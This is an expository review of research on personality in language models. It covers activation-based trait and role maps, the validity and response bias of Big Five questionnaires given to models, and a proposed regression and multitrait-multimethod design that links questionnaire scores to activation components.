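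For each scale, Geng and colleagues found the five characters with the highest ratings and the five with the lowest. They told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct that it was one of these characters, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, and asked it to respond to an everyday situation. The model responded three times as each character to each of ten situations, which gave 150 responses for each pole of the scale. GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses, and Geng and colleagues kept only those that clearly expressed one pole. The trait vector is the difference between the average activations for the two poles.

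They also tested the judge by having four people read 100 of the responses without knowing which pole the prompt had asked for. Of the responses the judge would have kept, most readers chose the intended pole for 79 percent, "hard to tell" for 15 percent, and the opposite pole for 6 percent. That is acceptable for an average over many responses, but some of the trait vectors must be rather noisy.

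The human and model tables had an overall Mantel correlation of 0.765, but they matched much better for some traits than for others. For a typical scale, the model's correlations with all the other scales agreed with the human ones at 0.80. The best-matched scales included empath–psychopath and bitter–sweet. The worst included insider–outsider and Coke–Pepsi, which volunteers may well have found hard to apply to a character like Hamlet.

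Character names affected the result in two ways. Without them, Qwen often failed to portray harmful traits. When the prompt gave only the trait, 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable responses at the harmful end, and adding a character's name solved the problem for all 18. On the 220 traits for which every method worked, names also brought the model's table closer to the human one:

| What the prompt contained | Mantel correlation |
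|---|---|
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 0.775 |

A prompt that named a character without mentioning the trait worked better than one that named only the trait. This may be because each character combines several traits. Petyr Baelish, for example, is ambitious and disloyal as well as cunning. If other cunning characters resemble him, the direction for "cunning" will include some of their ambition and disloyalty. In the human table, too, two traits correlate when the same characters have both. Names may therefore improve the match by bringing in what the model knows about particular characters, even if they don't give a purer measure of the trait. The figure of 0.635 is probably the fairer estimate of how far the model connects the traits by itself.

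### Competence and warmth

In a principal component analysis of the 385 trait vectors, the first component accounted for 37 percent of the variance, the second for 22 percent and the third for less than 10 percent. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy and precise–vague loaded heavily on the first, which Geng and colleagues call intellectual competence. The second, which they call social warmth, included warm–cold, forgiving–vengeful and sunny–gloomy. They point out that in 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues found very similar axes in people's impressions of others.

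The two components account for only part of the match with the human ratings. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from every trait vector, the Mantel correlation was still 0.61.

In the earlier dialogue test, where Qwen read the quoted lines of 256 characters, the typical correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.328 across all 385 traits. It was 0.403 across the 195 traits on which the human and model tables agreed best, and on those traits the correlation for Michael Corleone was 0.77.

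None of 10,000 random shuffles produced such a high typical correlation. But Geng and colleagues shuffled the traits rather than the characters. If most fictional characters resemble one another and the model produces a similar profile for all of them, the correlations could be positive even if the profiles don't distinguish between characters. A tougher test would check whether Corleone's profile fits his own ratings better than those of the other 255 characters. The failures suggest that the method does respond to individual characters to some extent, because the profiles of characters who talk in misleading ways were wrong in understandable ways.

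### Why the two maps differ

Lu and colleagues found that the largest difference was between theatrical characters and ones like the Assistant, while Geng and colleagues found that the largest differences were in competence and warmth. Both results could be correct, because the studies measured different things.

| | Role map | Trait map |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct |
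| What each vector represents | The average activation for one role | The difference between two poles of a trait |
| What the researchers sampled | 275 roles, many of them not human | 385 scales, with fictional characters at each pole |
| Layer | Middle | 20 of 28 |
| Largest component | Theatrical to Assistant-like | Competence |

The most important difference is probably between averaging and subtracting. In the toy example, the warm bard minus the cold bard is (8, 2) − (8, −2) = (0, 4), and the warm clerk minus the cold clerk is also (0, 4). Theatricality is the largest component in an analysis of the four roles, but subtracting the poles of a warmth scale removes it entirely. It would return only if the list of scales included one whose poles differ in theatricality, such as dramatic–restrained.

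Something similar would happen in a real model. Geng and colleagues' prompts put Qwen in character at both poles, so subtracting one pole from the other cancels whatever all role-play has in common. Lu and colleagues' trait vectors are also differences, but their prompts didn't assign a named character. A model told to be calm and methodical probably stays close to its default Assistant, while one told to be flippant has to move away from it, so the difference between the two can still include how Assistant-like the model is.

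The samples also affect the size of each component. The ghosts and tricksters on Lu and colleagues' list probably made the theatricality component larger, much as the masterminds and lovable fools changed the first component in the earlier example. In a trait analysis, a component grows when more scales involve it. If the website had used another 50 scales about kindness, warmth might well have come first. The percentages for competence and warmth therefore partly reflect which scales the website included.

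The first components of the two maps may also partly reflect the same underlying difference, despite their different names. Evaluators and analysts are presumably precise and knowledgeable, while tricksters and bards are more likely to exaggerate, and factual–exaggerating is one of the scales that load heavily on the competence component. Testing this would require building both maps in the same model and measuring the angle between their first components.

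### What the components can tell us about the Big Five

Neither study reports five rotated factors, so neither confirms nor refutes the Big Five in language models. Human ratings mostly don't show the Big Five without rotation either, and the unrotated components of trait vectors look much like mixtures of the familiar traits. Geng and colleagues' competence component combines "diligent", which belongs to conscientiousness, with "deep" and "knowledgeable", which are closer to openness. Their warmth component includes kindness, cheerfulness and freedom from gloom, which normally belong to agreeableness, extraversion and low neuroticism. Five traits could produce this pattern before rotation, but so could a model with only two broad dimensions.

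One number in the study by Geng and colleagues might seem to favour the Big Five. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, based on the variances λ of its components:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The effective number of components is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and it equals the total number of components if they all have the same variance. For the 385 trait vectors it is 5.16. Two large components followed by many small ones can give this value, and the variances here follow that pattern, so 5.16 doesn't mean that the model has five traits. Reaching 90 percent of the variance takes 21 components.

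The components that explain the most variance may not be the best place to look for the Big Five. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of finding Big Five directions in a model's activations. One used regression to find the direction that best predicted a text's score on a trait, and the other took the direction of greatest variance. At the last token of the text, the two directions were almost at right angles. So a direction that predicts a trait can account for little of the variance, and an analysis that keeps only the first few components could miss it.

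Geng and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test, because they include human ratings and model vectors for the same 385 scales. A researcher could extract five components from each, rotate both sets by the same rule, and calculate the congruence between them. If the human ratings of fictional characters didn't produce the Big Five either, researchers could conclude little about language models from not finding the Big Five in the model.

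## Giving personality questionnaires to models

Questionnaires are the easiest way to get trait scores for a language model. A researcher gives the model an item such as "I am the life of the party", asks for a number from 1 to 5, and scores the answers as if a person had given them. Any model that answers with numbers gets a score on every trait, so the result always looks like a personality profile. Researchers disagree about whether these profiles mean anything. Some report scores that meet the usual standards for human tests, while others find that the scores mainly reflect how a model uses the answer scale.

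### How to administer an inventory

People filling in a questionnaire can see the earlier questions and remember their answers, but researchers can choose whether a model sees either. Many studies put each item in a new conversation, so that the order of the items has no effect and the model can't look consistent merely by matching its previous answers. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran an inventory both ways. Llama 2's answers loaded more strongly on the main components when it could see its earlier answers.

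The researcher must also decide how to read the answer. They can let the model write a reply and pick out the number, or compare the probabilities the model gives to "1", "2" and so on, and take the highest. Written answers depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a question normally gives the same answer. At higher temperatures the answers vary, and repeated runs show by how much.

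To test whether wording affects the answers, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase their questionnaire items, corrected the results by hand, and gave both versions to their 17 models and, for comparison, to 150 people. The models' answers stayed acceptably consistent across the two versions, and also when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency much more, especially in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B.

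Some items may need more than rephrasing because they describe things a chatbot doesn't do, such as going to parties. *Personality Without Persons?* assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing language models. The original human items did not meet an acceptable standard, but items adapted for models could.

The most important choice is whether to question the default Assistant or assign the model a persona. A default model often gives the same answer to a question every time, even at higher temperatures, and answers that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Sühr and colleagues could not run a factor analysis on their default models for this reason. Personas create the variation needed for these statistics, but the researcher is then measuring the characters the model plays.

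### The case for inventories

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran the most thorough study in favour of inventories, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several from PaLM, an older Google family.

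To get a sample from a single model, the researchers combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents. The biographies hardly mention personality. One respondent likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. Each respondent answered 419 items, one at a time, from the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI-44 and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. For each item, the researchers used the option the model gave the highest probability as the answer.

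Serapio-García and colleagues then applied the checks that psychologists use on new tests. Reliability means that the items of a scale agree with each other. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with each other, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Values of Cronbach's alpha above about 0.8 usually count as good, but long scales reach them easily. With 60 items per trait, as in the IPIP-NEO-300, an average correlation of only 0.24 between items gives an alpha of 0.95.

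Convergent validity means two tests of the same trait agree, so extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with extraversion on the BFI. Discriminant validity means tests of different traits agree much less. Serapio-García and colleagues required correlations between tests of the same trait to exceed those between tests of different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The table shows some of the results.

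| Model | Correlation between two tests of the same trait | Average gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base model) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
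| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, larger ones generally did better. Five reached the required gap of 0.40: the four in the table and a second 62B version of Flan-PaLM that was trained differently. Jung and colleagues count eight successes. Eight models also have a favourable overall rating in the study's summary, but that rating partly reflects how well prompts could change a model's scores. The published abstract claims valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

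The gaps also show that the traits were far from independent. For GPT-4o, a correlation of 0.90 with a gap of 0.48 means that scores on different traits correlated at about 0.42 in absolute value. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure is 0.56. The desirability factor that keeps appearing in trait words may explain part of this.

The remaining check is for criterion validity, which means that a score relates to other measures as it does in people. Agreeable people are less aggressive, and in the larger models higher agreeableness scores likewise went with lower aggression scores. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. However, the scores for aggression and values also came from questionnaires, which the model answered in the same role. The correlations therefore show that its answers fit together across questionnaires as people's do, but not that its behavior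 matches its answers.

Serapio-García and colleagues also changed the scores deliberately, using 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to request nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level correlated with the resulting IPIP-NEO score at 0.80 or higher on average. The task is fairly easy, since a model that has just read that it is extremely talkative only has to recognise an item about being talkative. Still, the larger models weren't simply moving every answer up or down, because their scores for the other traits stayed fairly stable.

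GPT-4 can also imitate particular people's answers. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had it play real people with different Big Five profiles, and its scores agreed closely with those people's self-reports. Its answers were more consistent than the people's own and separated more neatly into factors, which may be a sign of caricature.

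### A simulated population of 310 agents

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the 2004 English-language trait-adjective study behind HEXACO, replacing its 310 human volunteers with 310 characters played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the characters' biographies, which included hobbies and facts about personality. The characters had 272 different occupations, in proportions that roughly matched the 2021 census for England and Wales.

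Each agent rated itself on about 1,700 adjectives, using a nine-point scale, and explained each rating. All 310 agents gave the same answer for seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "sadistic" and "illiterate". Safety training probably explains most of these cases, and it narrows the range of characters a simulated population can include.

Mercer and colleagues compared solutions with different numbers of factors. In the six-factor solution, they found recognisable counterparts of honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, although each consisted mainly of words for the unfavourable end of the trait, such as words for dishonesty. The other three factors were harder to match with HEXACO. Emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only in the seven-factor solution.

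The six factors explained 19.7 percent of the variance, close to the 20.2 percent in people. But the strongest adjective had a loading of 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study, which again suggests that agents are more consistent than people. The agent and human factors overlapped little in words. The best match between them scored 0.15, where 1 means identical, though this compared only the 30 highest-loading adjectives.

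Three of the six factors had alphas above 0.9, and the other three had negative alphas. Mercer and colleagues read the negative values as a sign of poorly matched words. That may be too harsh, because alpha also turns negative when a scale mixes words from opposite ends of a dimension without reverse-scoring one end.

GPT-4 wrote the biographies and answered the questions, so the factors partly reflect its assumptions about what sort of person becomes a plumber or an accountant. The study is therefore good evidence about the characters GPT-4 invents, but weak evidence about its default Assistant or about people in England and Wales.

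### Trait and response bias

The main case against inventories is based on how models answer reverse-keyed items. Sühr and colleagues gave three models the 50-item IPIP Big Five Markers and compared them with about a million people who had taken the test online. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Once the reverse-keyed items are reverse-scored, a consistent respondent should score about the same on both kinds of item. The average difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was larger than 89 percent of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

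Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this observation into a measurement model and applied it to 56 chat models. They write respondent i's answer to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias bᵢ is the respondent's tendency to answer towards the high or low end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and εᵢⱼ is noise.

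On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3, so the answers to forward-keyed items average θ + b and those to reverse-keyed items average 6 − θ + b. A higher trait level pushes the two averages apart, while a bias moves them in the same direction. This makes it possible to separate the two:

trait = 3 + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − 3

If a model's answers average 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones, its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8) / 2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8) / 2 − 3 = 1.0. The model is close to neutral on extraversion but shifts its answers one point towards "agree" on average. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give it 4.2, which looks very outgoing, while one with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which looks shy.

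For this model, the difference that Sühr and colleagues calculated is 4.2 − 2.2 = 2.0, which is twice the bias. Their results for real models therefore correspond to biases of about 0.3 to 0.75.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave each model the IPIP-NEO-300 at a temperature of zero, with every item in a fresh context. They correlated the mean answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items across models and, separately, across 20,993 people. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive.

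| Trait | Correlation across 56 models | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

The share due to bias follows directly. If trait and bias are independent and item noise is negligible, both means have a variance of σθ² + σb², and their covariance is σb² − σθ². The correlation ρ is therefore (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²), which gives

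share due to bias = σb² / (σθ² + σb²) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 percent of the variation between models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 percent of the variation between people. Across the five traits, its share is 81 to 90 percent in models and 9 to 16 percent in people. The sample of models is small, but even the lowest correlation in any of the confidence intervals, 0.42, would put the share in models at 71 percent.

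Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items, but leaving them out lowers the correlations only slightly, to between 0.55 and 0.74. Confusion over words like "not" doesn't explain the result either, since it hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negation.

These percentages describe differences between models. If every model were equally agreeable, bias could account for all the differences in their agreeableness scores, even if each model's agreeableness were real. A high share of bias therefore means that an inventory is a poor way to rank models on a trait. It doesn't show whether any single model has the trait, though Meyer and colleagues also found that most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint.

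Bias declines somewhat as models become more capable. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the correlation was never stronger than 0.25 and was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias. Their typical bias matched that of the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the best models remain outside the human range when compared with the average person. That comparison seems too strict, because when thousands of people are averaged, those who agree too much and those who disagree too much cancel out.

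Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is unlikely to be simple eagerness to please. Each model's tendency was fairly stable within the same kind of questionnaire.

### Why a biased test can look reliable

On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, a tendency to agree raises every answer, which makes the items correlate and increases alpha. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, most of them about risk-taking, which ranged from having all items keyed in the same direction to having an even balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items. In models, an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its items, compared with −0.41 in people.

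The models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 on one-sided instruments, which a researcher would normally take as strong evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to around zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52.

Behavioural tasks had the same problem. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear to seek risk. Researchers can avoid this by making option A the risky one in half of the problems. Models were more biased on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. Meyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contain more about personality tests and how people usually answer them.

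### What the factor analyses found

*Personality Without Persons?* gave the most suitable of its five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. This figure can't be compared directly with the 81 to 90 percent above, which measures how much of the difference between models is due to bias. But both results suggest that trait differences between models are small.

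Scores on four of the five traits also rose and fell together, with correlations of at least 0.92. Post-training seems to contribute, because chat models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base models. A tendency to agree with items could also produce these correlations if the inventory had few reverse-keyed items. The two explanations differ on neuroticism, which should fall as the other scores rise if models are presenting themselves favorably, but rise with them if models simply agree with everything.

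In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether answers from repeated runs of a single model have the same structure as people's answers. They gave the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item scale of dark traits, such as sadism, to 365 people in the UK and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. Each run had a randomly chosen temperature between 0 and 1.

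They first used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well this reproduces the correlations between items. The human data fitted only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 the analysis gave impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 it failed to reach a solution. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so they had to leave it out. On the dark traits, the other two models' answers were too weakly correlated for any factor analysis.

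Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and each run as a new respondent, but nothing in their design gave the runs different personalities. If GPT-4 portrays the same default Assistant each time, 400 runs are closer to one person taking the test 400 times, and most of the variation between them comes from random word choice. The failure to find the human HEXACO dimensions shows that the default character doesn't vary along them from run to run, but GPT-4 might still show them when playing different people.

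Sühr and colleagues did use different characters, taking persona descriptions from Serapio-García and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 complete the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI-44, 100 times in each version of the experiment. They then extracted five components and applied varimax rotation. In human data, the items for each trait then load on their own component, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. None of the models produced this pattern, whether or not their earlier answers were in the context. Only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

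### Do the two sides contradict each other?

The studies sampled very different things.

| Study | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 50 biographies in 25 prompt formats, for each model | Larger chat models pass most checks |
| Mercer and colleagues | 310 characters played by GPT-4 | Partial match with HEXACO |
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 questionnaires per model, mostly with personas | No five-factor structure |
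| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs of each default model | No HEXACO structure |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 default chat models | Differences are mostly bias |
| *Personality Without Persons?* | 244 models | Four of five traits merge |

The favourable results come from characters, and most of the unfavourable ones come from default models. This difference alone could produce much of the disagreement, because bias accounts for a smaller share of the variation in scores when respondents differ more in the trait. Suppose the bias has a variance of 0.25 in two samples. In a sample of default Assistants whose trait levels have a variance of only 0.04, bias accounts for 0.25 / 0.29 = 86 percent of the variation. In a sample of misers, saints and recluses with a trait variance of 1, it accounts for 0.25 / 1.25 = 20 percent, which is not far from the human figure. The second sample's answers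 would look reasonable even though its members are just as biased.

When one model plays all the characters, bias may matter even less. If the model leans towards "agree" by the same amount in every role, the bias shifts all the scores equally and can't create differences between characters.

The reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues report is also hard to explain by a general tendency to agree. Between 40 and 60 percent of the IPIP-NEO-300's items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so such a tendency would push alpha towards zero. Yet Flan-PaLM 62B's alphas were in the mid to high 0.90s. Its simulated respondents must have differed in how they responded to the content of the items, though they could have differed in how desirable their answers were overall rather than on five separate traits.

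So it's quite possible that a model can play consistently extraverted and introverted characters while its default Assistant has no stable level of extraversion that an inventory can detect. Meyer and colleagues studied default models because they consider these the most relevant to actual use. That focus suits someone choosing between chatbots, but it doesn't show whether questionnaires can distinguish the characters in persona space.

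Sühr and colleagues also used personas but still didn't find five factors. Their test was stricter, because Serapio-García and colleagues mainly compared total scores, which can look sound even if individual items load on the wrong factors. The models also differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat had already missed the required gap between traits in the earlier study, so poor results for these families aren't surprising. A biography about hiking or peanut allergies is also unlikely to make a model's conscientiousness vary much.

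An experiment could settle most of this disagreement by having many models play the same few hundred characters, with clear and varied personalities, and answer a balanced inventory as each one. Researchers could then estimate traits and bias for every pairing of model and character. If each character's traits stay the same across models while the bias depends on the model, both sides are right about their own samples.

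### A checklist for usable scores

1. State whether the respondent is a default model or a character, and draw conclusions only about that.
2. Use an inventory with about as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items for each trait, and remove or adapt items that make no sense for a chatbot.
3. Put each item in a fresh context. If the study needs a shared context, change the order of the items between runs.
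4. Report forward and reverse means separately, along with the bias they imply. A score of 3.2 with a bias of 1.0 should not appear in a table as plain 3.2.
5. Repeat the test with the answer options reversed, and with numbers replaced by letters. Meyer and colleagues also propose reversing the scale for only half of the items, which might separate trait from bias without new wording, but they haven't tested it.
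6. Rephrase the items and compare the change in the model's answers with the change in people's answers to the same rewording.
7. Run every condition several times to measure noise, and count the models or characters, not the runs, as the sample size.
8. Publish the number of refusals and of items that always got the same answer, since dropping them silently changes what the test covers.
9. Check the correlations between traits and the loadings of individual items before interpreting five scores. A high alpha is not enough.
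10. Compare the scores with what the model does in ordinary tasks. Jung and colleagues found that models with less sexist questionnaire answers did not write less sexist reference letters.

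## Comparing questionnaire scores with activation components

When a model plays a few hundred characters, researchers can describe each one by its questionnaire answers, which give five trait scores, and by the model's activations, which give a position on each component of persona space. If the extraverted characters all lie in one part of that space, the two descriptions support each other. If they are scattered, at least one of the descriptions doesn't capture their extraversion.

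No published study seems to regress inventory scores on the components of role vectors, though several recent studies come close. The regression would be simple to run.

### The regression

1. Choose several hundred characters with varied personalities, and set about a fifth of them aside.
2. Have the model answer a balanced inventory as each character, with every item in a new conversation.
3. Have it also answer some ordinary questions as each character, and average its activations over the responses. Activations recorded during the questionnaire would partly reflect the number the model was about to give.
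4. Run a principal component analysis on the characters that were not set aside, and use it to calculate every character's component scores.
5. Regress each trait on the component scores, again without the characters set aside.
6. Predict the traits of the characters set aside, and compare the predictions with their inventory scores.

If all scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the equation for extraversion is

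E = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + e.

Here z₁ and z₂ are a character's scores on the first two components, and e is the part of the extraversion score they don't predict. Principal components are uncorrelated across the characters used to find them, so each β is the correlation between extraversion and that component.

Suppose extraversion correlates 0.5 with the first component and 0.4 with the second. The two components together explain 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, or 41 percent, of its variance. A character who is one standard deviation above average on the first component and half a standard deviation below on the second has a predicted extraversion of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.3 standard deviations above average.

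The two shares can be added only because the components are uncorrelated. In a different set of characters, the same two directions might correlate at 0.3. If their correlations with extraversion stayed the same, together they would explain (0.41 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²), or 32 percent, of the variance in extraversion.

The characters set aside are needed because adding components always improves the fit to the others, even if the components have nothing to do with personality. With 220 characters, 20 irrelevant components would explain about 20 / 219 = 9 percent of the variance by chance, and 219 would explain all of it. For the characters set aside, the measure is

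R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

This can be negative, which means that the regression did worse than guessing the average every time.

Characters from the same story should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the regression might pick up a general tendency for characters in *Succession* to be disagreeable, and so appear to predict the personality of a *Succession* character left out of the training data. The two versions of a role in Lu and colleagues' analysis would also have to stay together.

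A model may represent a trait even if R² is low, because the direction that predicts the trait may account for little of the variance in the activations and so be left out of the components. Regressing the scores on the whole activation, with a penalty for large weights, would help to show whether this has happened or the model doesn't represent the trait.

### From coefficients to a direction

To get a component score, one subtracts the average activation ā from the character's activation a, projects the result onto the component's direction u, and divides by the component's standard deviation s. The predicted extraversion is therefore also a projection:

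w · (a − ā), where w = (β₁/s₁)u₁ + (β₂/s₂)u₂.

Suppose the first component has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 4. Then w = 0.05u₁ + 0.10u₂. Dividing by its length, 0.112, gives the direction (0.45, 0.89). The direction points mostly along the second component, even though extraversion correlates more strongly with the first. This is because the characters are less spread out along the second component, so a step of a given length covers more standard deviations there.

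A character who is one standard deviation more extraverted is on average 0.5 × 10 = 5 units further along the first component and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units further along the second. The direction of this average change in activations, 5u₁ + 1.6u₂, is 46 degrees away from w.

The direction w is the right choice for a probe, which predicts extraversion from activations. It might be a poor choice for steering, because adding a lot of w pushes the activation furthest along a component on which real characters differ little.

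### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Even a high R² does not show what the questionnaire scores and the activations have in common. If extraverted characters also tend to be kind and capable, a component for general desirability will predict their extraversion scores without representing extraversion separately.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts all the correlations in one table. An invented example for a set of characters might look like this, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

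| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, activations | Agreeableness, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Agreeableness, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Extraversion, activations | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
| Agreeableness, activations | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.90) |

In this example, the two methods agree fairly well on each trait, with correlations of 0.60 for extraversion and 0.55 for agreeableness. As they should, these clearly exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.25 and 0.20) and also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.35). Same-method correlations tend to be higher than different-method ones because they reflect the method's faults as well as any real connection between the traits.

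If the 0.25 and 0.20 were both 0.55, the questionnaire and activation scores for extraversion would still agree as well as before. But the questionnaire's extraversion score would predict agreeableness in the activations almost as well as it predicted extraversion, so the agreement between the methods would mostly reflect something the two traits share.

Serapio-García and colleagues used the same logic to compare one questionnaire with another. Comparing a questionnaire with activations is a more demanding test, because two questionnaires share most of their weaknesses.

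The regression scores can't serve as the second method, however, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the questionnaire scores. If the questionnaire's extraversion scores partly reflect desirability, the regression's scores will too, even for new characters. The activation scores should come from trait vectors that researchers built without the questionnaire, for example with the contrastive method. The regression instead measures how much of the questionnaire's information persona space contains.

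### Three controls

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the trait scores among the characters and repeats the whole analysis many times, including any search for the best layer or number of components. The R² for new characters should be higher with the real scores than with nearly all of the shuffled ones. This rules out chance but few other explanations for the result.

If a character's description mentions that she never stops talking, the model's activations will reflect those words whether or not the model represents anything more about her. To check whether the activations capture more than the text of the descriptions, the researcher embeds each description with a separate model, reduces the embeddings to the same number of components and uses them in the same regression. If the descriptions explain 38 percent of the variance in extraversion for new characters and the activations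 explain 41 percent, the activations add very little. If the activations explain much more than the descriptions, this would suggest that the model infers things about its characters that the descriptions leave out.

**Response bias.** A model may lean towards "agree" more strongly when it plays theatrical characters. Suppose an inventory has only forward-keyed items, and trait and bias contribute equally to the variation in its scores. A component that correlates 0.5 with the bias and not at all with the trait would still explain 12.5 percent of the variance in the scores. With a balanced inventory, the researcher can separate trait from bias, as Meyer and colleagues do, and run the regression on each to see whether a component predicts the trait or only how a character answers questionnaires.

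### 406 characters in Llama 3.3 70B

The closest published work is *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (December 2025), which uses whole activations instead of role components. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five inventory as each of 406 fictional characters and explain every answer. As Logan Roy, the head of the family in *Succession*, the model strongly agreed that it felt little concern for others and explained that it tended to put its own interests first.

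These explanations became the character's description. The researchers then gave Llama each description with ten general instructions, ranging from describing a difficult decision to naming the primary colours, and recorded its activations at every layer. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and used linear regression to predict the score from the averages.

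Ten items answered from 1 to 5 can give only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 averaged points. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, each with its own weight in the regression, and that many weights can fit 41 points perfectly whatever the scores are. A close fit is therefore little evidence of a real relationship, and the regressions have to be tested on new material.

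For this, the researchers prompted Llama to answer in keeping with particular trait adjectives and projected its activations onto the five directions. Adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait separated cleanly, most clearly in the middle to late layers, and the directions for different traits overlapped little. This is good evidence that the directions carry information about the traits beyond the wording of the inventory. But sorting adjectives into high and low is easier than predicting how extraverted a new character is, so the result doesn't provide a figure equivalent to the 41 percent in the invented example.

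The text-embedding control is especially important in this design because a description that mentions Tony Soprano's quick temper more or less repeats his answer to "I get irritated easily". The activations could predict his score because the prompt paraphrases the questionnaire, even if the model doesn't combine his traits into a broader picture. The descriptions can also reveal who the character is. ChatGPT-5 identified Tony Soprano from his description with a stated confidence of 95 percent, so Llama may have drawn on what it already knew about him.

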